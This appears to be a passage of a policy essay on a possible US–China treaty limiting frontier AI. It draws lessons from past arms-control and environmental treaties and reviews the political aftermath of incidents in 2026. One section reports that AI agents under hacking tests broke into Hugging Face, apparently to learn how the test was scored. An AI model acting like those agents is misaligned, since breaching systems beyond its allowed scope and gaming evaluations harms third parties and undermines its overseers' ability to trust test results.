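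Most plausibly, then, the United States and China would first agree on the main limits, bring in the chip suppliers before the agreement takes effect, and open it to other states soon afterwards. The UN's scientific panel could be useful even before the two countries agree. If its experts could narrow down the point at which AI becomes dangerous, they would reduce the kind of uncertainty that made cooperation collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. The panel has members from many countries, so Beijing might trust its findings more than an American laboratory's. Washington would probably be harder to convince, since it voted against the panel's members.

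## What do past treaties suggest about membership?

The United States and China could agree on a limit on AI and invite other states to join later. Treaties have also started without the strongest powers, or with a group that the rest gradually joined. People looking for precedents usually begin with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

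Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, which governments controlled from the start, while private companies build AI for almost every purpose. AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade everyone of the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It offers ideas such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it shows that governments have seriously discussed proposals as drastic as the Baruch Plan. None of that is evidence that a treaty modelled on a nuclear one would work for AI.

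Researchers also cannot rerun the nuclear age with different rules, and treaties that governments never attempted leave no record. Suppose governments face twenty dangers, open talks on eight, sign treaties on four and succeed with three. Anyone who studied only the signed treaties would find a 75% success rate, although governments had dealt with only 15% of the dangers. Past treaties are therefore better evidence of how a membership rule works once states want an agreement than of whether they will want one.

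| Treaty | Who led the negotiations | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States, Britain and Japan | Those three, France and Italy | Germany and Soviet Russia |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Almost every state | India, Israel and Pakistan; China and France until 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mainly industrial countries | Eventually every UN member | China and India at first |
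| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Canada and other willing states | 162 states | China, India, Russia and the United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | States without nuclear weapons | 75 states | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### When the main powers settle the terms

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them still under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships that he wanted to see scrapped. Japan asked for a battle fleet 70% as large as the American one and accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. (American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that it would settle for 60%.)

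In the negotiations for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, France accepted a much smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States but refused any limit on submarines. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies then competed in building them. Five members were enough for a while because no other country had a significant fleet. The peace treaty of 1919 had disarmed Germany, and Soviet Russia, which the Americans had not invited, had few working ships.

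The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT in much the same way. In August 1967 they gave identical drafts to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The drafts allowed nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded one before 1 January 1967. Other governments could not change that rule, but they won a promise of disarmament talks, stronger wording on civil nuclear technology, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. China and France joined only in 1992, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*.

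According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw that they would gain by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share a similar idea of what a stable balance would look like.

The NPT also required little of the two states that drafted it, since both kept their weapons. A limit on frontier AI would restrict its likely drafters more than anyone else. In that respect it is closer to the naval treaty, which required the leading powers to scrap their own ships and lasted less than fifteen years.

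### When willing states go ahead without them

Governments tried to ban landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state could block a decision, but in May 1996 they agreed only to tighter restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted a text, and the final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the majority refused. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

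The convention achieved a lot among its members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines, and that 157 of the 162 members say they hold none. Recorded casualties fell by more than half in the first fifteen years but have since risen, to at least 6,929 in 2025, as non-members such as Russia and Myanmar laid mines in large numbers. Ukraine, a member, has also laid them, and five of Russia's neighbours have left. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that 35 states never joined.

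States without nuclear weapons used the same approach in 2017 and adopted a treaty banning them by 122 votes to one. At the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the president of the General Assembly said that 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed but not ratified (ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear*, 2026). No NATO member has joined. The treaty has not removed any warheads, because none of its members had any. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, and nine years may be too short to judge whether it will.

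Members of the mine ban had mines to destroy, which probably explains most of the difference between the two treaties. Governments that wanted to limit AI without the United States and China should therefore ask what they could give up or withhold. Most could only express disapproval. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold what they supply to chipmakers, though they would be defying their ally, the United States.

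### How the Montreal Protocol drew others in

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American companies used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and industry insisted that no affordable substitutes existed. But in October 1986, DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if governments gave it a reason to. Eleven months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, although poorer countries had taken little part in the talks.

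The Montreal Protocol could not bind anyone until at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances (UNEP, *Article 16*). A government that ratified early therefore did not have to worry about cutting alone while its competitors carried on. The United States used about a third of all CFCs, so the others could hardly have reached two thirds without it.

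Trade restrictions on outsiders came next, in stages set out in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Within a year of entry into force, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. They would then list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban importing those too. Finally, they would consider a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which could have included electronics. An outsider that could prove it was following the rules could ask for an exemption. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the restrictions also discouraged companies from moving their factories to countries that had not signed.

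The Montreal Protocol's method of calculating consumption gave exporters of ozone-depleting chemicals a reason to recruit new members. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 rich members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 80 tonnes makes 90 tonnes, imports none and sells 20 to a non-member. Before 1993, its consumption counted as 70 tonnes, within the limit. Afterwards it counted as 90, so the country had to cut production or persuade its customer to join.

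Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the cuts for ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. Rich members could also exceed their own production limits by 10 to 15% to supply them, so that poorer members would not need to build new plants. The drafters expected the delay to do little damage because these countries used so little. But China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, and at 0.3 kilograms each they would have used 570,000 tonnes a year. That is about half of the 1.16 million tonnes consumed in 1986, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*.

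China and India would not join on those terms. In London in June 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch to substitutes. They set its first budget at $160 million for three years and allowed up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries joined over the following year. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's budgets through the end of 2026 total about $6.2 billion.

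These measures reinforced one another. In an invented example, a state saves 6 by staying outside and using cheap CFCs, but loses 10 multiplied by the share of its trading partners that have joined. It will join once that share passes 60%, or 30% if the fund pays it 3. Each state that joins increases what the remaining states lose by staying out, so a treaty can grow quickly once it passes this point but may stay small if it doesn't. The Montreal Protocol's first members accounted for two thirds of consumption.

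It is hard to tell how much each measure contributed. The threat of trade restrictions was already in the 1987 text, yet China and India held out until there was money, which suggests the threat was not enough for countries with large markets of their own. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) likewise attributes the protocol's success to the deal over the fund and the transfer of substitutes. Growing evidence of damage to the ozone layer might also have brought in some countries anyway. At the members' meeting in 1992, one speaker complained that a great many countries had not paid their contributions to the fund (UNEP, *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*).

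### Could chips play the same part?

Several proposals would use AI chips much as the Montreal Protocol used trade in chemicals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, non-members could not buy chips but could rent time on monitored ones in member states. If that brought in too few countries, members could stop renting to non-members and cut off their access to AI models.

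Few of the countries that import all their chips plan to train a frontier model, so they would give up little by joining and lose a lot by staying out. China would be harder to pressure, as it is with sanctions, and if it stayed out, it could sell its own chips to other countries outside the agreement.

Chips may therefore be most useful for bringing in other states after the United States and China have agreed. Finke imagines a first group of the NATO countries and China, which would then press the rest to sign. A state that refused would be cut off from both American and Chinese chips.

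An AI treaty could apply the Montreal counting rule to chips. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. Suppose the American allowance were a million chips a year and every chip sold to a non-member counted against it. If American companies sold 100,000 chips to non-members, they could install only 900,000 at home, so they would have a reason to want those customers to join the treaty.

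Other parts of the Montreal model fit AI less well. People could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators because substitutes were on the way. Nobody can offer a safe substitute for a more powerful AI model, or make money selling one, as DuPont hoped to do with CFC substitutes. Chips also last for years, so an embargo would only slowly affect a state that had stockpiled them.

A ten-year delay made sense for CFCs because countries that used small amounts did little harm. But a single training run above the limit might be dangerous wherever it took place. Poorer states could therefore have extra time to set up or pay for inspections, but they would have to observe the limit from the start.

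A chip embargo would depend on a few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart think shared export controls would be hard to maintain if one country later broke the agreement. If the United States left, the remaining members would lose control of the supply of Nvidia's chips. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry with the members' help and then withdraw, so they would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips.

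Trade restrictions could cover AI products too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would hurt companies that sell AI services abroad much more than it would hurt developers that let anyone download their models for free, as several Chinese companies do.

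### Whose ratification should count?

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from signing to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | Any 40 states | 15 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 members with two thirds of consumption | 15 months |
| NPT | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 40 months |
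| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 members, including rich countries with 55% of rich countries' emissions | Almost 7 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

If a treaty enters into force after a set number of ratifications, no single state can veto it, but it can also take effect without the states that matter most. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead requires ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. China, Russia and Britain wanted this requirement because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

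India regarded the list as an attempt to pressure it into joining and blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to three, but India could still keep the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify it. Today the treaty lacks ratification by nine of the 44 listed states. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify (the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999); and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the nine can cite the other eight as a reason not to ratify. The treaty has still had some influence. Its monitoring stations are running, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

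The Kyoto Protocol did not name any state that had to ratify it. Instead, it required ratification by industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55% of the group's emissions in 1990. Even the United States had produced only 36%, so it could not block the protocol alone. But President Bush's rejection of the protocol in 2001 gave Russia a veto, because Russia had produced 17% and the other remaining countries only 47%. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

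A minimum share of computing power would be an awkward condition for bringing an AI treaty into force. By the previous section's estimates, the United States has about 75% of the power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. With a threshold of 55%, the treaty would need the United States to ratify it but could take effect without China, so it could bind American companies and not Chinese ones. For both ratifications to be required, the threshold would have to be above 85%, and the two governments would then have to agree on how many chips China has.

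It would be simpler to name the two countries and add a modest number of others, much as the NPT did. Naming the main chip suppliers as well would make an embargo more secure, but it would give each supplier a veto to trade for concessions, as Russia did.

A waiver can limit the delay when a treaty needs many ratifications to take effect. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, required ratification by every state in the region and by outside powers, but it let each state waive these conditions for itself. Eleven had done so by 1969, and the treaty was in force among them decades before Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify it in 2002. With a similar clause, the United States and China could start limiting AI without waiting for the slowest supplier to ratify.

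### What would the have-nots receive?

States without nuclear weapons promised in the NPT never to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology, promised them help with it, and committed every member to negotiate towards disarmament. These states also got their neighbours' promise not to build a bomb, which for many probably mattered more than the rest.

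The disarmament promise set no date or number. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 12,241 by January 2025. The treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final text in May 2026, for the third time in a row. Frustration over disarmament was one reason other states wrote their own ban in 2017.

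States with few chips and no frontier developers might ask for cheap access to AI models, chips at inspected sites, or money for power stations and data centres. Hatz describes NPT+, a proposal by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues under which only some states would have advanced AI, and those states would accept rules on its use and share the benefits. The Montreal fund's example suggests that states seeking benefits should ask for specific amounts and dates. The fund's members negotiate a new budget every three years, and anyone can see who has paid, whereas an NPT member that feels it has received too little civil technology has no agreed amount to cite.

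Help with a civil technology can also contribute to a weapon. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers of AI would have similar worries about shipping chips, and would probably rather offer access to models running in their own data centres, where they could monitor use and cut it off. The receiving states might prefer chips to avoid being monitored or cut off.

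Many governments would object that such a treaty makes a temporary lead permanent. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could divide the world in the same way over AI. The objection is stronger for AI, because a country can become rich without nuclear weapons but might fall far behind if it had to rent its AI from American or Chinese companies on their terms. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

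Defenders of a limit can answer that most of these countries would not have frontier AI without a treaty either. They would face whatever a race produced, including a catastrophe, with no say in it. The MIRI draft is also more equal than the NPT in one important way, because its ceiling on training applies to the United States and China too. Other countries could eventually catch up with a leader that had stopped. But the leaders would keep their chips and existing models, so the answer is convincing only if the ceiling actually constrains them and the promised benefits arrive.

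When the NPT's 25-year term ended in 1995, poorer members could have insisted on another fixed period and asked for progress on disarmament before the next vote. Instead, the members extended the treaty indefinitely in exchange for a set of principles and a stronger review process. Under an AI treaty with a fixed term, poorer states could make their renewal depend on what they had received, but this would give them leverage over the United States and China only as long as those two countries needed them to report chips and admit inspectors.

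## What do past treaties suggest about timing?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after five states had tested nuclear weapons. A year earlier, the Outer Space Treaty had banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had put one there. Governments that want to limit AI face a similar choice between acting early and waiting until they know more.

People who favour an early agreement argue that states accept neutral rules more readily when none of them knows who will win, and that states give up little by banning a technology before companies and armies depend on it. People who would rather wait reply that governments seldom give anything up for a danger they cannot see, and that inspectors need time to develop their tools. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control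 while nobody knows what harm it will do, but control has become expensive by the time the harm is clear.

AI is at both stages at once. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no industry depends on one. But investors, armies and many companies already depend on the models and data centres that might lead to one, and the United States knows it is ahead.

### Two early bans

In the early 1960s, American officials saw little reason to put nuclear weapons into orbit, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The UN General Assembly called on states in October 1963 not to station such weapons in space. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in June 1966, and they signed the final text in January 1967. The treaty included no system for inspecting satellites. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could send a warhead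 part of the way round the Earth. The United States chose not to call this a violation, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

Blinding lasers look like a better precedent, because armies were closer to using them. By 1995 the US Army was developing a laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The United States dropped its objections to a ban that September, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a ban in October. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even though these can also injure eyes.

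In both cases, states gave up something they could easily do without. A government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world would see no good substitute for it. The same convention has had much more trouble restricting autonomous weapons, because armies value them. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists say that a few drones able to strike independently are already in use but that armies have not deployed them widely. There may still be time for an early ban, though the Geneva talks produced only an agreement to keep talking.

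### The warheads that SALT I left out

In the 1960s, American engineers worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These missiles would have been easiest to stop before anyone had tested them, because each side could watch the other's test flights from a distance. Once a design worked, satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone.

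The United States carried out its first tests on 16 August 1968. Four days later, as President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce arms talks with Moscow, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks did not start until November 1969, by which time American testing was well advanced.

In April 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, which would have preserved its lead because the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. The offer included on-site inspections of a kind Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up. Neither side accepted the other's offer. The United States began deploying the missiles that June, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited launchers but not warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own version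 in 1973. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American negotiations, said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

Historians doubt that either government made its offer seriously, so talks in 1968 might have failed too. But the case shows how one side's progress can make a neutral rule unequal within a couple of years. A large training run is a little like a test flight, in that it is easier to detect than what it produces. Inspectors can look for the chips while the run is under way, but the finished model fits on a few storage drives.

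### What can a shock change?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought two of them close to nuclear war. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, but the three governments had been negotiating since October 1958. In August 1962, before the crisis, the Americans and British had already proposed a ban on all tests except those underground. Such a ban needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's tests from outside its territory. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the proposal then but accepted it the following July.

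The Cuban missile crisis probably made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise, though Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason. The crisis did not settle their argument about inspections. The Soviet Union would allow three a year on its territory and the United States wanted at least seven, so they left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty and continued them for decades.

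The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 led to a treaty even faster. Five months later, governments signed a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before, which gave the drafters a starting point. The accident made a treaty urgent, especially since the Soviet Union had at first said nothing. But a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994.

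Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly after a shock. The 2001 case supports the claim about speed, since the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism seventeen days after the attacks. The attacks created the support needed to pass this order, but diplomats had already written much of its wording for a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified.

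COVID-19 was a far deadlier shock, but it has not yet produced a treaty in force. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They did so by postponing the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that members failed to finish the annex in eight rounds of talks. After the ninth, in November 2026, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No state can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains.

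Everyone had seen the danger of a pandemic, but that did not settle who should get the vaccines. Governments moved faster where they already had a treaty to build on. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The Pandemic Agreement left a difficult question to an annex, and nothing in the agreement applies until the annex is finished. Finke's plan for AI would also postpone a difficult question, the conditions for lifting the limits, but the limits would apply in the meantime.

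Political interest may fade before diplomats can use it. If it halved every six months after a shock, negotiators who finished in six months because they had a text ready would still have half of it, while those who needed 30 months would have about 3%. Interest can last longer than that. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe find governments took radical proposals for controlling atomic energy seriously between 1944 and 1951, but none of those proposals succeeded.

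### How long do treaties take?

The table counts from a formal mandate where there was one, and otherwise from the start of formal talks.

| Agreement | Mandate or talks | Months to signature | Further months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 57 | 2 |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | 7 | 8 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | 30 | 4 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | 72 | 6 |
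| Chemical Weapons Convention | Early 1984 | About 107 | 51 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | 30 | 15 |
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | May 1986 | 4 | 1 |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | Early 1994 | About 20 (to adoption) | 33 |
| Mine Ban Convention | October 1996 | 14 | 15 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | Not open for signature after 60 | – |

The median time to signature is 30 months, and the median time to entry into force is about four years. The sample is not random and leaves out talks that collapsed, so a new negotiation would probably do worse. Counting from the starting dates also excludes earlier work. For example, the Red Cross held its first expert meeting on blinding lasers in 1989.

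The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had the most intrusive inspections of the signed agreements, took the longest to negotiate. The test ban might have taken longer still if the negotiators had insisted on inspecting underground sites. A limit on AI training would also need inspections, but most of the negotiation would be between two governments, and SALT I and the Outer Space Treaty show that two superpowers can reach a deal fairly quickly once both want one.

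AI can change a lot in 30 months. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. Over 30 months, it would grow about 25-fold at the slower rate and about 1,200-fold at the faster one.

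That range is very wide, and both rates may change. METR later lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours. Success on software tasks also doesn't show when people would lose control of a system. But even at the slower rate, models would be much more capable when negotiators signed a treaty than the ones they had in mind when they started.

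### Did the incidents of 2026 produce agreements?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Employees called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay that prompted Fudenberg and Koh's model.

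Amodei wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions to slow China's progress, but he also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Within a week, his appeal for restraint had become another subject of dispute. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and confrontation. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said China had "already rejected" a slowdown.

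The incidents clearly prompted action in the US Congress. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack, but the bill might not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November.

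Other bills had different causes. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said that one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating, was largely a reaction to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed making developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* compares this with a voluntary testing scheme that Trump had ordered on 2 June. The government was therefore moving towards testing before the attack, which can explain at most why some members of Congress wanted to make it compulsory.

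As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on which of these ideas should become law, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. The November elections may help. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But because the question combined AI with data centres, many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would still need votes from at least 11 Republicans.

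The international effects are harder to trace. Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks in May, so the July attack cannot have caused that decision. The attack is a more plausible cause of the American proposal for an AI incident alert system, which ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported in September, because the proposal dealt with exactly this kind of event. By then, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). VOA reported that Bessent also spoke of sharing methods for testing advanced systems before the Shenzhen meeting.

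Trump promised "joint guardrails" in November, after a series of technical outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director (KJZZ). The outages, the attack, the elections and Xi's own wishes could all have contributed, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much each did.

Elsewhere, American policy hardly moved. Six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said the United States would press the G20 not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), and their programme treats AI mainly as a field for innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. On 25 November a UN committee backed a larger UN role in discussing civilian AI over American and European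 objections, but by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

Some shocks pushed the United States and China apart. After American officials began to suspect that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties tried to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, described by Lau and colleagues, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Associated Press reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as threats to his country. A government that interprets an AI incident as evidence of a hostile rival may want a stronger AI programme of its own instead of a treaty.

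By early December, the incidents had probably led to several bills and a proposal to exchange warnings, but no binding limit. Similarly, in the year of Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, long before they agreed on safety rules. It is too soon to call 2026 a failure, because less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and the test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis. However, the test ban's negotiators had a draft treaty to return to, while American and Chinese officials have not published even an outline of a limit.

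### When do the leader and the follower want to bargain?

The size of the leader's advantage in an AI race, and whether it is growing, affects which deals each side will accept. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and that each side loses 3 to the danger and expense of racing. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, a race is worth 6 to it and −2 to the follower. A freeze that preserved the leader's advantage might be worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the follower, while a common ceiling might be worth 5 to each. Both would prefer the freeze to a race, but the leader would reject the ceiling. If the leader's chance were 70%, a race would be worth 4 to it and 0 to the follower, so both would accept either deal.

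A follower that expects the leader's chance to fall from 90% to 70% next year therefore has a reason to wait. It could get 2 from a freeze now or hold out for 5 from a ceiling, so it should wait unless it thinks it would lose more than 3 from another year of racing. If the leader's chance is instead about to rise from 70% to 90%, the leader has a reason to wait, because it can hope for a freeze later instead of a ceiling today.

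The prospects for a treaty are worst when each side expects its position to improve with time. American officials may expect export controls to widen the US lead in AI, while Chinese officials expect their own chipmakers to close it. Both would then wait, although at least one would be wrong. Epoch AI's estimates of the lead have varied too much since 2023 to show whether it is growing or shrinking.

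Spying can also make a lead smaller than it looks. Hatz describes Toby Ord's argument that Soviet espionage undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and that rivals would stay close behind an AI project even if it had similar security. A leader that took this seriously would have less reason to hold out for a freeze. But Hatz also reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Equal rivals might agree on fair terms more easily but also have more reason to cut corners until they do.

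The earlier cases fit this pattern reasonably well. Both superpowers had carried out many nuclear tests by 1963, and neither had weapons in orbit in 1967, so in each case a common rule affected them about equally. But the United States was five years ahead in testing missiles with several warheads, and each government proposed the rule that suited its own position.

### What could governments prepare now?

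Scientists prepared for a complete nuclear test ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of experts on detecting underground explosions. Its members exchanged earthquake data and ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they could base its monitoring system on methods that had already worked.

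Preparing too hastily can backfire. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed on a network of about 180 posts to monitor a nuclear test ban. Within months, new American data from underground explosions suggested that the network would miss more tests than they had thought. The United States asked to reopen the question, and Soviet officials suspected a trick. Estimates of how well an AI agreement can be monitored should therefore state their uncertainty, and both sides should expect to revise them.

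Baker and colleagues recommend funding research on AI verification, running pilot programmes and having experts try to defeat the proposed devices. Companies could start some pilots voluntarily. None of this requires a rival's consent, so it can begin before negotiations do. If engineers need three years to develop and fit a secure processor, and diplomats need 30 months to reach signature, engineers who wait for the talks to begin will finish six months after the signing.

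Diplomats could also agree on what counts as a training run or an incident, and write drafts with the numbers left blank. They would need drafts for different situations, because a text written for an American lead might be useless if China had caught up.

The United States could also prepare the legal powers that a joint pause would require, and the AI Kill Switch Act would supply some of them. Such a law might make talks easier to start. Before the September summit, according to the Associated Press, an account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies. That may be partly a bargaining position, but passing an American law would test it, and would barely reduce the American lead if the law did not slow companies down until the government used it.
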